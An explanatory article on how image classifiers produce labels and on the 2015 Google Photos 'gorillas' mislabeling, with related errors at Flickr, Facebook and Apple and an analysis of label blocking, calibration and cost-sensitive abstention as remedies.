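# When deployed classifiers mislabel people and things: the Google Photos error and similar failures

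## How a classifier arrives at a label, and what its makers have to specify

A classifier is a computer program that assigns one or more labels to an input, such as a photo or a comment. Photo apps use classifiers to sort pictures into albums and make them searchable, and websites use them to filter comments. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that one of the most widely discussed classifier mistakes occurred in 2015, when Google Photos applied the tag "gorillas" to an image of Black people.

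A modern classifier learns how to pick a label from examples, rather than following rules that people wrote. Its makers shape the outcome indirectly, by choosing which labels to allow, which examples to collect and how to score mistakes.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. If someone photographing a cat takes a step to the left, all of the pixels change, even though the picture still shows the same cat. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a computer vision lecture, lists changes in viewpoint among the basic difficulties of classifying images, along with changes in light, cluttered backgrounds and objects half hidden behind others.

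The classifier turns the pixel values into one score for each label on a fixed list, its label set. For each label, the simplest method multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The lecture's smallest example has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1, or −96.8. "Dog" has its own weights, which give a much higher score of 437.9. A neural network stacks many layers of this kind, with a simple non-linear step between them, and still ends with one score per label.

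Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, which makes them awkward to compare across photos. Most classifiers therefore pass them through a formula called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, exp(zᵢ) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power zᵢ, and the sum underneath runs over every label in the set. The result, pᵢ, is the label's confidence score. Stanford CS231n works this through for a photo of a cat and a label set of three:

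| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The exponentials sum to about 188.7, and 164.0 is 87% of that, so this classifier mislabels a picture of a cat as "car" with a confidence score of 0.87. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so adding 100 to all three leaves the last column unchanged. Because that column must sum to one and the only labels are cat, car and frog, the classifier would divide the full confidence score among those three even for a photo of a horse.

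One more step determines what appears on the screen. The makers set a threshold, and the app shows a label only if its confidence score is higher. With a threshold of 0.8 the cat turns up under "car". With 0.9 the app shows no label, which engineers call abstention. (Apps that put several tags on one photo often score each tag separately instead of making the tags compete, but the threshold does the same job there.)

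A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the labels it gives with that confidence are correct. Softmax doesn't guarantee calibration. Its output has the form of a probability distribution but doesn't necessarily match the true probabilities, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, and networks tend to be overconfident. How overconfident they are seems to depend on their design. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that modern deep networks were substantially more overconfident than earlier ones. It also cites Minderer and colleagues, who found that Vision Transformers, a newer type of image model, tend to be better calibrated than the older convolutional type, at least on inputs like those they learned from.

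A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number before softmax. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers "car" from 0.87 to 0.70 and raises "cat" from 0.13 to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would no longer show the wrong label, but it still wouldn't show the right one, because the division never changes which label ranks first.

### Training and testing

The weights start out more or less random. Training adjusts them using training data, a large collection of examples that already have labels. A loss function measures how bad the scores are for each example. The training program averages this measure over the examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average, then repeats this many thousands of times.

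For classifiers the usual loss function is cross-entropy. For one photo it is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence score on the correct label:

L = −log p(correct label)

The example classifier gave the cat photo a score of 0.13 on "cat", so the loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04. A score of 0.87 would have given a loss of 0.14, and a perfect 1 would have given zero. A classifier that scored all three labels equally would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10, on every photo, which is lower than the example classifier's loss on this one. Only the correct label's score enters the formula, so the loss is 2.04 whether the other 0.87 is on "car", on "frog" or on a label that would insult someone in the photo.

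A large network can reach a low loss on its training data and still do badly on new photos, so developers hold some data back. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, explain that developers typically try several designs, compare them on a slice of the training data set aside for this, and use the test set only at the end. The result is often a single figure, the held-out accuracy, which is the share of test photos labeled correctly.

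That average can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test photos show people from a small minority, and the classifier gets 50 of those wrong along with 200 of the other 9,900. Its accuracy is 97.5% overall but 50% for the minority. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that accuracies fail to carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, although the ranking of models mostly does. A test set is therefore reasonably good for choosing between two classifiers, but a poor guide to how often either will err in a phone app. Yet such scores have become the dominant way to evaluate models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

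### What the makers choose

The arithmetic described so far needs no human judgment while it runs. People choose the label set, the training data, the threshold and the tests beforehand, and decide what the labels stand for and how serious each mistake is.

Someone has to write the list of labels a classifier chooses from. If the list leaves out something that users photograph, the classifier can only label it as something else. If the list includes something that no photo can show, such as a person's character, every use of that label is a guess. Katzman and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the label and the photo are each harmless but the combination is offensive. Developers can check for such combinations only if they think of them first, and Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to think of them all.

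Training data can include too few examples of some groups. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled photos that much of computer vision came to rely on. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on photos from countries such as Pakistan and India for several categories, including "bridegroom". A representative sample doesn't fully solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and that may be too few examples to learn from.

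The makers also have to decide what the labels stand for. Often nobody has recorded the thing they care about, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in its place, such as grades for a student's success. Suresh and Guttag use two invented colleagues to show why it matters whether the problem is a bad proxy label or a shortage of data. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her co-worker's program for rating job candidates gives women lower ratings, so he also collects more data on women. This doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias.

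A team can choose how much weight to give each kind of mistake without noticing. Plain cross-entropy and plain accuracy treat all wrong labels as equally wrong, so a team that uses them by default has accepted that weighting. In practice, mistakes differ in how much harm they do and what kind. Some deprive people of a resource or an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Others do representational harm, which means they demean, stereotype or erase a group. Katzman and colleagues argue that image tagging is especially exposed to representational harm because people infer from the tags what is worth noticing in a picture and how to describe the people in it. On their account, this harms the standing of the whole group, including members who never appeared in the photo.

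Representational harm can occur without an error. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Results that matched it would be accurate but might still reinforce a stereotype.

A low threshold lets through more false positives, meaning labels or alerts for things that are absent. Raising it reduces these errors but also suppresses correct labels. People may disagree about the right setting. Suresh and Guttag suggest that when software predicts crime, the police may care most about not missing any high-risk people, while the communities they patrol may care most about avoiding false alarms.

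If the test data come from the same source as the training data, they share the same gaps, and performing badly on some group barely lowers a classifier's score. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, also counts choosing the wrong metric as a fault in evaluation. It lists separately the use of a model for a purpose its makers never designed it for. Good results on the original task offer little reassurance in that case.

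### Specification and robustness

AI safety researchers call the work of making these choices specification. Rudner and Toner (2021) define it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as conveying to a learning system precisely what its designers want from it. They distinguish what the designers want (the ideal specification) from what the designers build into the system (the design specification) and from how the system behaves (the revealed specification). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls these levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour. For an image classifier, the wish is a model that labels any image correctly, while the blueprint is a model that mislabels as few as possible of the images in one particular training set.

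In a specification failure, a system fits the labels, data, loss function and tests its makers gave it but still does not do what they wanted. The term is used broadly here to cover all the choices above. For example, the specification is at fault if the three-label classifier files a photo of a lorry under "car" because the list has no "lorry". In a robustness failure, the goal was right but the model fails on unfamiliar inputs. This happens if the list is fine but the training photos show cats only in daylight, and the classifier labels cats as frogs after dark.

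The change from daylight to darkness is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use. Standard theory rules out such shifts by assuming that training and test data are drawn independently from identical distributions, as *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains. Photos from the phones of millions of users are not guaranteed to meet this assumption.

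*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) precisely defines the distinction between robustness and specification problems, though for learning agents rather than classifiers. Each of its small grid games has two scoring rules. One is the reward the agent receives, and the other, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. A game poses a robustness problem if the two rules are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Outside such games, the hidden rule is only implicit in what the designers hope for, so nobody can simply compare it with the reward.

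*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offers a more general test. It counts an objective as wrong if pursuing it leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. By that test, a missing label or a slanted proxy label is a specification failure, since more training would not help. Thin training data is harder to classify. *Concrete Problems* puts insufficient or poorly curated data among the cases where the objective was right. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) instead treats bad behaviour under distribution shift as a form of misspecification, because the designers may never have considered what they wanted in unfamiliar situations. A practical argument for this broader view is that people choose the training data just as they choose the labels, and a team that leaves a group out of the data has not specified what the system should do for that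 group.

A remedy for one failure can leave the other untouched. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls robustness often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a system can be reliably competent at the wrong objective. Held-out accuracy is a weak guard against either failure, because it is measured against labels that may themselves be wrong and it can miss fragility. *Alignment of Language Agents* describes a result that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, in which many different models can reach the same low loss on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, but some of them still do badly once the inputs change. A developer who has only those two figures cannot tell whether the model they are about to deploy is one of these.

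## Google Photos and the "Gorillas" album, 2015 to 2026

In May 2015, Google released Google Photos, a stand-alone app that stored people's pictures and automatically sorted them into albums by what they showed. Two years earlier, the company had launched a photo search tool built on a neural network. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how the team built it. They started with about 2,000 labels, mostly popular ones from Google's social network, Google+, and kept the 1,100 on which the classifier was most precise. They trained it on about 5,000 images per label. These images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a tidy close-up, while a personal photo of one may include many other things. The team thought the classifier handled this difference well.

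Rosenberg also wrote that the 2013 system's mistakes "often seemed quite reasonable to people", such as taking a donkey for a dog. But if visual resemblance makes a mistake reasonable, confusing a person with a gorilla would also count as reasonable. Google has not said how much of that system remained in the 2015 app, so this is only background to the 2015 error.

### The album and Google's response

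On Sunday, June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had put a series of photos of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, in an album titled "Gorillas". The photos were taken at a concert. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné was scrolling through the app's new albums and had already seen that the software correctly identified his brother's graduation.

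Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had collected to get such a result. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* noted that the screenshot also showed albums of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, which seemed to be labeled correctly. Techweez (2015) reported that searching for "gorillas" also brought up pictures of the same friend. Android Authority reproduced a follow-up post in which Alciné added that the app made the mistake only with photos of the two of them together.

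Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect for social products, replied within an hour and a half, according to Ars Technica's *Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015). CBS News put it at about two hours. He asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account and promised a fix for that evening. On Tuesday, he confirmed that Google had removed the "gorilla" label from the app altogether.

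Zunger also told Alciné that the error was "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. If that list existed before the launch, at least one senior person at Google had thought of this kind of mistake and considered it very serious. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Google was still trying to work out exactly how the error had happened, according to a July 1 news report reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015).

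The label was so offensive because racists have long compared Black people to apes. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril traces the comparison to 18th- and 19th-century scholars, such as Louis Agassiz, who claimed that non-white people had a separate origin. The album is a clear case of representational harm because it repeated this insult.

### Rival accounts of the cause

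Google published no technical account of the error. The explanations come from people who worked there, and they don't fully agree.

Zunger gave the first explanation on Twitter within days. In posts quoted by NDTV, he said such problems can come from obscured faces and from the need for "different contrast processing" for different skin tones and lighting. He said that Google used to have a problem with tagging people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons". According to Ars Technica, he also said the team still had work to do on photos in which the app failed to recognize a human face. These remarks suggest that the software first misses the face, and then nothing prevents an animal label from ranking highest.

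Some of the details fit. Concerts are often dark, and the error seems to have affected only one set of pictures. If the app had generally confused dark-skinned people with gorillas, Alciné's other photos of himself and his family should have ended up in the album too. A later error in Apple's photo app followed a similar pattern. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of Damien's late grandmother, who was Black. The black-and-white picture shows her lying down with her eyes closed and a hand against her head, and Damien had emphasized the contrast between her skin and her white shirt. The same library has several pictures of her, but Apple's software mislabeled only this one.

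But Google was still investigating at the time, and Zunger was listing things that can cause such errors, not explaining what had gone wrong with Alciné's photos.

In 2023, two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave a different explanation in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*. They said that the company had not put enough photos of Black people in the training data, and that it missed the problem because it hadn't asked enough employees to try the feature before the launch. Both sources were anonymous, and the article gives no figures for how many photos there were or how many would have been enough.

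In a 2017 essay, *Asking the Right Questions About AI*, Zunger said that the training data included a wide range of people of all races. He contrasted this with an HP webcam whose developers had trained it only on white faces, but conceded that photographic standards for a good image still favored white faces.

These statements can all be true. A collection can include people of every race and still have too few of some. If a classifier learns what a person looks like from 5,000 pictures, and 5% of them show Black people, it has 250 such examples, of which perhaps a handful are dim or show a partly hidden face. A classifier trained on such a collection would do worst on the kind of photo Zunger described. So the two sides may disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. It is still unclear whether more photos of Black people would have been enough to prevent the error, or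 whether Google would also have had to change how the software handled contrast and hidden faces. Answering that would require the makeup of the training data and the error rates for different skin tones under the same lighting, neither of which Google has published.

Outside evidence that skin tone mattered is suggestive but indirect. The writer at Techweez got the app's face grouping to work in June 2015 and found that it did very well on white faces but made many mismatches on African ones, especially in low light. That was one person's informal impression, and grouping faces is a different task from labelling objects. Kayser-Bril later ran something closer to an experiment, using cartoons. Google Vision, an online labelling service, labelled a picture of dark-skinned characters "Mammal" but did not give that label to a slightly modified version with lighter skin. Darkening the skin of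 other cartoon characters was usually enough to make the service label them as animals. Because little else changed between the pictures, poses or hidden faces are unlikely to explain the different labels. But these were drawings, and the service was not Google Photos. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes, including unbalanced training data and racist tagging by the people who labelled it, and says that nobody can identify the right one without an independent audit.

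#### Did the app also label white people as animals?

Zunger also wrote in his 2017 essay that the system had classified white people as dogs and seals. Users of an online forum later argued about this claim. Some complained that journalists had ignored it and so made an ordinary defect look like a racial one. Others replied that the only evidence was a passing remark by a former Google manager, with no screenshot, and that someone would have posted a picture if users had seen such labels on white people.

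The complaint about journalists is at least partly wrong, since Ars Technica and NDTV both reported the remark about dogs in 2015. One participant found that Zunger had also mentioned seals on Twitter that year, so he did not invent that detail two years later as an excuse. The claim is also plausible because other companies' software has made this kind of mistake with white people. Kayser-Bril mentions that an iPhone labelled a white colleague's children "Animal".

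But it doesn't show that the app treated everyone alike. That would require knowing how often the app gave each group an animal label, and Zunger gave no numbers. He also said that Google "used to have" the problem with dogs, which could mean that engineers had fixed it before the public saw the app. If so, they had removed the version of the error that affected everyone and released the app with one that affected Black users.

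One forum user made an argument that holds even if the error rates were equal. People look rather like other apes, so any classifier can be expected to confuse them sometimes, but labeling a person a gorilla is much worse than labeling them a seal because of a history that appears in no photo. More pictures would make the mistake rarer without teaching the classifier that it was worse than others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly suggested that the training probably treated all mistakes as equally serious. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told WNYC that people would have to explain to the machine why specific mistakes were wrong, and that this would take thousands or millions of examples.

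### Similar errors at Flickr and Facebook

Google could have learned from a mistake at Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned. Flickr introduced automatic tags in early May 2015. By May 21, more than five weeks before Alciné's post, CNN (2015) was reporting that Flickr had tagged a portrait of a Black man with "ape" and "animal". Flickr had also tagged photos of concentration camps with "sport" and "jungle gym".

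Flickr had also tagged a picture of a white woman in face paint "ape" and "animal", and CNN inferred that the software did not seem to take skin color into account. Two photos are too few to support that. The paint changed how the woman's face looked, whereas CNN mentioned nothing unusual about the man's portrait. Flickr corrected both pictures, but the tags on the camp photos were still there when CNN published its report. The company said that the software would learn from its mistakes when users deleted wrong tags, so the people in the photos, or whoever had taken them, had to find the insults first.

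The camp photos are a useful comparison because they had nothing to do with skin. A fence or a metal frame may well look like playground equipment, and "jungle gym" is a harmless label on most pictures. The result resembles the offensive combinations that Katzman and colleagues describe, except that here the photo showed something terrible, which the label trivialized.

Facebook's error came six years later, with a video that the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had uploaded in June 2020. In the clip, a white man apparently called the police about a group of Black men celebrating a birthday. Facebook's software asked viewers whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, heard about the prompt from a friend and posted a screenshot in September 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*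 (2021). Facebook apologized for an "unacceptable error", switched off the whole topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause.

Google and Facebook each acted after someone publicly posted a screenshot. Groves directly asked her former colleagues to escalate the matter. It's hard to know how many people saw similar labels and never complained.

### Two tests of the block

After the 2015 incident, Zunger said Google was working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words to be careful about in photos of people. Journalists have since tested Google Photos twice to see what had changed.

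The first test was in Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Wired loaded 40,000 images, many of animals, into Google Photos and searched for different species. The app did well on pandas and poodles, but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. The app could also find capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". A general failure to recognize primates wouldn't easily explain this pattern, but blocking a few words would. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked them.

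Wired then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two conservation groups. Searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" returned some of them, so the block had not hidden the pictures from every search. In a third test, with more than 10,000 images from face recognition research, a search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photos of men of any race. The app evidently handled words for race poorly too, though this test doesn't show whether it could distinguish Black people from apes.

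In 2023 The New York Times ran a smaller test of four companies' photo services, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection had pictures of all of them. Apple Photos gave similar results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because the app could read the word on it. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned gorillas mixed with other primates, and its results for other animals were equally imprecise. Google and Apple could find lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people.

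Taken together, the two tests suggest that Google's block had grown:

| Search in Google Photos | Wired, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | no results | no results |
| chimpanzee | no results | no results |
| monkey | no results | no results |
| baboon | worked | no results |
| orangutan | worked | no results |
| lemur | not reported | worked |

The newspaper used so few photos that bad luck might explain its result for one species, but it seems unlikely to explain the results for all of them. Google's statement also points to a broad block. Its spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

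Apple declined to comment on its app, but users had noticed the gap by 2019. The blog post *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019) describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a collection that included gorilla photos. A month later, someone complained on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that a search for "monkey" failed even though the same monkeys appeared under "animals". As far as outsiders can tell, Apple had put a similar block in place without having had a scandal of its own.

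It is unclear from these tests whether the underlying classifiers had improved. The New York Times also tried Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla. It did return other gorilla photos as visual matches, so Google's software could match gorillas by appearance. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people and were holding back because another mistake would damage their reputations.

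### Search in 2026

Both apps have changed a great deal since 2023. In September 2024, Google began to offer more descriptive searches and early access to Ask Photos, which uses the company's Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). Google later combined Ask Photos with the older search, so that a simple query such as "dogs" gives results immediately while Gemini works on harder ones. Apple lets people with newer devices search for a description such as "Maya skateboarding in a tie-dye shirt". Models of this kind can match a picture to a phrase that isn't on a preset list of labels, so removing a label no longer guarantees that the system won't make the connection. To prevent it, a company has to block certain search terms or filter the results.

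It is unclear whether either app can find a gorilla in 2026. The Museum of Failure's exhibition text, *Google PHOTOS*, says that Google's block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but describes no test. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. A block on the word "monkey" could explain this, but users also complain that Ask Photos can't find text in images, so it may just be a poor search tool.

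There is better evidence that Google still blocks some words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing, in Ask Photos and apparently in the older search too. The user who discovered this got the expected pictures by typing "hemp" instead. This closely resembles Wired's finding that the app could find a capuchin but not a monkey. It makes it more believable that Google still blocks "gorilla", but doesn't confirm it.

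### Was removing the label a good remedy?

Removing the label is easy to defend as an emergency measure. It took Google about two days, and it stopped the app from repeating the insult to anyone else while engineers looked for the cause. Google made the classifier abstain from the label "gorilla" on every photo, as if it had set that label's threshold above 1, the highest possible confidence score.

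The argument for keeping the block is that even a very low error rate would produce many mistakes at Google Photos' scale. The app had 500 million users by 2018. If each of them had 1,000 photos of people, and the app mistook a person for a gorilla once in a million photos, it would make the mistake 500,000 times. An error rate of one in a billion would still mean 500 cases, and a single screenshot was enough to start the controversy in 2015. Few people, meanwhile, need to search their photos for gorillas. For this reason, Margaret Mitchell told The New York Times, she had supported removing the label "at least for a while." Mitchell joined Google after the incident, later helped found its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team.

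Critics point out that the block did nothing to fix the underlying weakness. A classifier that fails to recognize a dark-skinned face in poor light will still fail, and it may choose another label that nobody has blocked. Damien's grandmother came up under "dog" in an app that had apparently blocked most primates. Google could block "dog" too, but people search for their dogs all the time, so it could not justify the block by arguing that the label is rarely useful. The same is true of "animal" and "mammal", the labels that Kayser-Bril found on dark-skinned cartoon figures.

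A block also prevents outsiders from checking whether the software has improved, because the app never uses the label. Google said in 2023 that it had diversified its image collections, and it did catch a similar error in its Nest home camera before release. Ordóñez asked how people could trust the software in other situations if the companies had not solved this one. The app also doesn't tell users that the search term is blocked. "No results" suggests that there are no gorillas in the collection, which is false for anyone who has photographed one. A short notice saying that the term is unavailable would take Google little effort and would avoid misleading users.

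A less drastic option was to allow "gorilla" only when the classifier was almost certain that the photo contained no person, which is close to Zunger's idea of words to be careful about in photos of people. This would have kept most of the zoo pictures searchable, but it relies on the software recognizing when a person is there, which by Zunger's account it sometimes failed to do. Another option was to set a much higher confidence threshold for the sensitive label. Google did this after AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, showed in 2020 that Google Vision had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". A higher threshold works only if wrong labels get lower confidence scores than right ones, and overconfident networks can give a high score to a bad mistake.

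Whether Google could safely have switched to one of these depends on how often its current software would label a person as an ape. The company could measure this without showing the labels to anyone, by running the classifier on a large set of photos of people and recording its output. If Google has done so, it has not published the result. Marconi's claim that the harm outweighs the benefit was very likely right in July 2015, but by 2023 it depended on an error rate that only Google could know, which makes it hard to check.

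## Whether a better loss function would have prevented the error

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses the "Gorillas" album as an example of an objective that engineers got wrong. He suggests that Google's training treated all mistakes as equally serious. If so, the company might have avoided the insult by specifying which mistakes were worst. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea on other images, and their results suggest that it matters how serious each mistake is, but that the loss function used in training is often the wrong place to account for it.

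### Russell's argument

Russell separates two roles for an image classifier. A classifier in a purely perceptual role passes probabilities to the rest of the system, such as 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, and another component decides what to do with them. It only needs to be accurate and well calibrated. A classifier in a decision-making role puts its top label directly on somebody's photo. Posting a label is an action with consequences, so the designers have to specify the misclassification cost, a number for how bad it is to label a thing of type A as type B.

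Russell thinks it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimized a fixed loss function that penalized all errors equally. Calling a person a gorilla would then have counted no more than confusing the two terriers. Russell infers this without citing evidence from inside Google, and says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. The guess is sensible because plain cross-entropy treats all errors equally by default. But what users see also depends on choices made after training, and Google has not said whether the 2015 app had stricter thresholds for some labels than for others.

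Russell doesn't think Google could simply have written down the right loss for each kind of error. With K labels, each true label has K − 1 wrong alternatives, so there are K(K − 1) losses to set. That is 999,000 for 1,000 labels, and 1,208,900 for the 1,100 labels in Google's 2013 photo search. Russell would instead have the algorithm represent its uncertainty about the losses and ask the designers questions, such as whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal. While the uncertainty remained large, the algorithm might leave some images unlabeled.

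### The expected-cost rule

Once there are probabilities and costs, the textbook way to combine them is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost:

R(a) = Σⱼ C(a, j) pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the true label is j, and C(a, j) is the cost of taking action a when the true label is j. The action can be to show a particular label or to show no label.

Suppose a classifier gives a photo a probability of 0.55 for "gorilla", 0.40 for "person" and 0.05 for "other". Suppose also that showing no label costs 0.3, because the user may fail to find the photo later. The next table compares two sets of costs. In the first, every mistake costs 1. In the second, calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 and every other mistake still costs 1. (These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.)

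| Action | Expected cost, equal costs | Expected cost, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| show "gorilla" | 0.45 | 400.05 |
| show "person" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| show "other" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| show no label | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the app has to show a label, it chooses "gorilla" when the costs are equal and "person" when they are unequal. If it can abstain, it should do so in both columns, so in this example the option to abstain would have prevented the insult even with equal costs.

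When the classifier is more confident, the unequal losses change the app's decision. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "gorilla", 0.08 to "person" and 0.02 to "other". With equal losses, showing "gorilla" has an expected loss of only 0.10, so the app shows it. With unequal losses, the expected loss is 80.02, so the app abstains.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the rule for when to abstain to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which a system should abstain whenever the expected loss from its prediction is at least the loss from abstaining, c. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the system abstains when its highest probability is 1 − c or less, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) shows. With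 c at 0.3, the threshold is 0.7.

With unequal costs, no single threshold on the top score will do. The app should show "gorilla" only if

1,000 × p(person) + p(other) < 0.3

Even if "other" has a probability of zero, the probability of "person" must be below 0.03% to justify the label "gorilla". A classifier that gives "gorilla" 99.9% and "person" 0.1% does not meet that threshold.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

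Chow's rule guarantees the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are right, but they don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore goes a little too far in objecting that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But when the threshold is 0.0003, it is hard even to know which side a photo's probability falls on.

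Neural networks are usually overconfident, which makes this worse because it pushes the scores of losing labels too close to zero. Suppose a network gives "gorilla" 0.9998 and "person" 0.0002. The expected loss from showing "gorilla" is then 0.2, so the app shows it. If the network is overconfident and needs a modest correction, dividing its raw scores by 2 before softmax, the probability of a person rises to about 0.014 and the expected loss to about 14, so the app no longer shows the label.

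Ordinary calibration tests would probably miss such an error. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average calibration error of 1.6 percentage points for a standard network on a large photo collection. That was among the best results in the paper's comparison, yet it is more than 50 times the 0.03 points at issue here. These tests also usually check the score of the top-ranked label, while this decision depends on the score of a lower-ranked one. Checking a probability this small directly would require a very large number of test photos.

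The mix of training photos can distort the probabilities too. Google trained its 2013 classifier on about 5,000 images per label, which would make gorillas look about as common as anything else. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard correction, which multiplies each label's probability by how much more common the label is in use than it was in training, then rescales the results to sum to one. If "person" and "gorilla" had equally many training photos, but users have 10,000 photos of people for every one of a gorilla, the first example's odds of 0.55 to 0.40 in favor of "gorilla" become about 7,300 to 1 in favor of "person". Even a loss function that weights both errors equally then gives the right answer. The correction assumes that each kind of photo looks the same in training and in use, which is doubtful for dim concert pictures. Google hasn't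 said whether the 2015 app made this kind of correction.

Whether the expected-cost rule would have kept "gorilla" off Jacky Alciné's photos therefore depends largely on the probability the software assigned to "person", which Google has never published. If it was 0.40, or even 0.01, a high cost would have blocked the label. But if the software missed the faces entirely, as Zunger's remarks suggest it sometimes did, the probability could have been 0.0001. The expected cost would then have been about 0.1, and the app would have shown the label anyway, unless Google had improved its recognition or set the cost far above 1,000.

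Blocking the label avoids relying on the classifier's scores. If the app should show "gorilla" only when the photo almost certainly doesn't show a person, and nobody can trust the scores at that level of certainty, then never showing the label is close to following that rule.

A rough calculation with the same invented losses favors the block unless the classifier is extraordinarily accurate. Each gorilla photo that the app labels correctly reduces the total loss by 0.3, and each person it labels a gorilla adds 1,000. Lifting the block therefore reduces the total only if the app correctly labels more than about 3,300 gorillas for each person it mislabels this way. If there are 10,000 photos of people for every gorilla photo, it must make this error in fewer than about one in 33 million photos of people. With a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the limit is still about one in 3.3 million.

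### Adding the costs during training or afterwards

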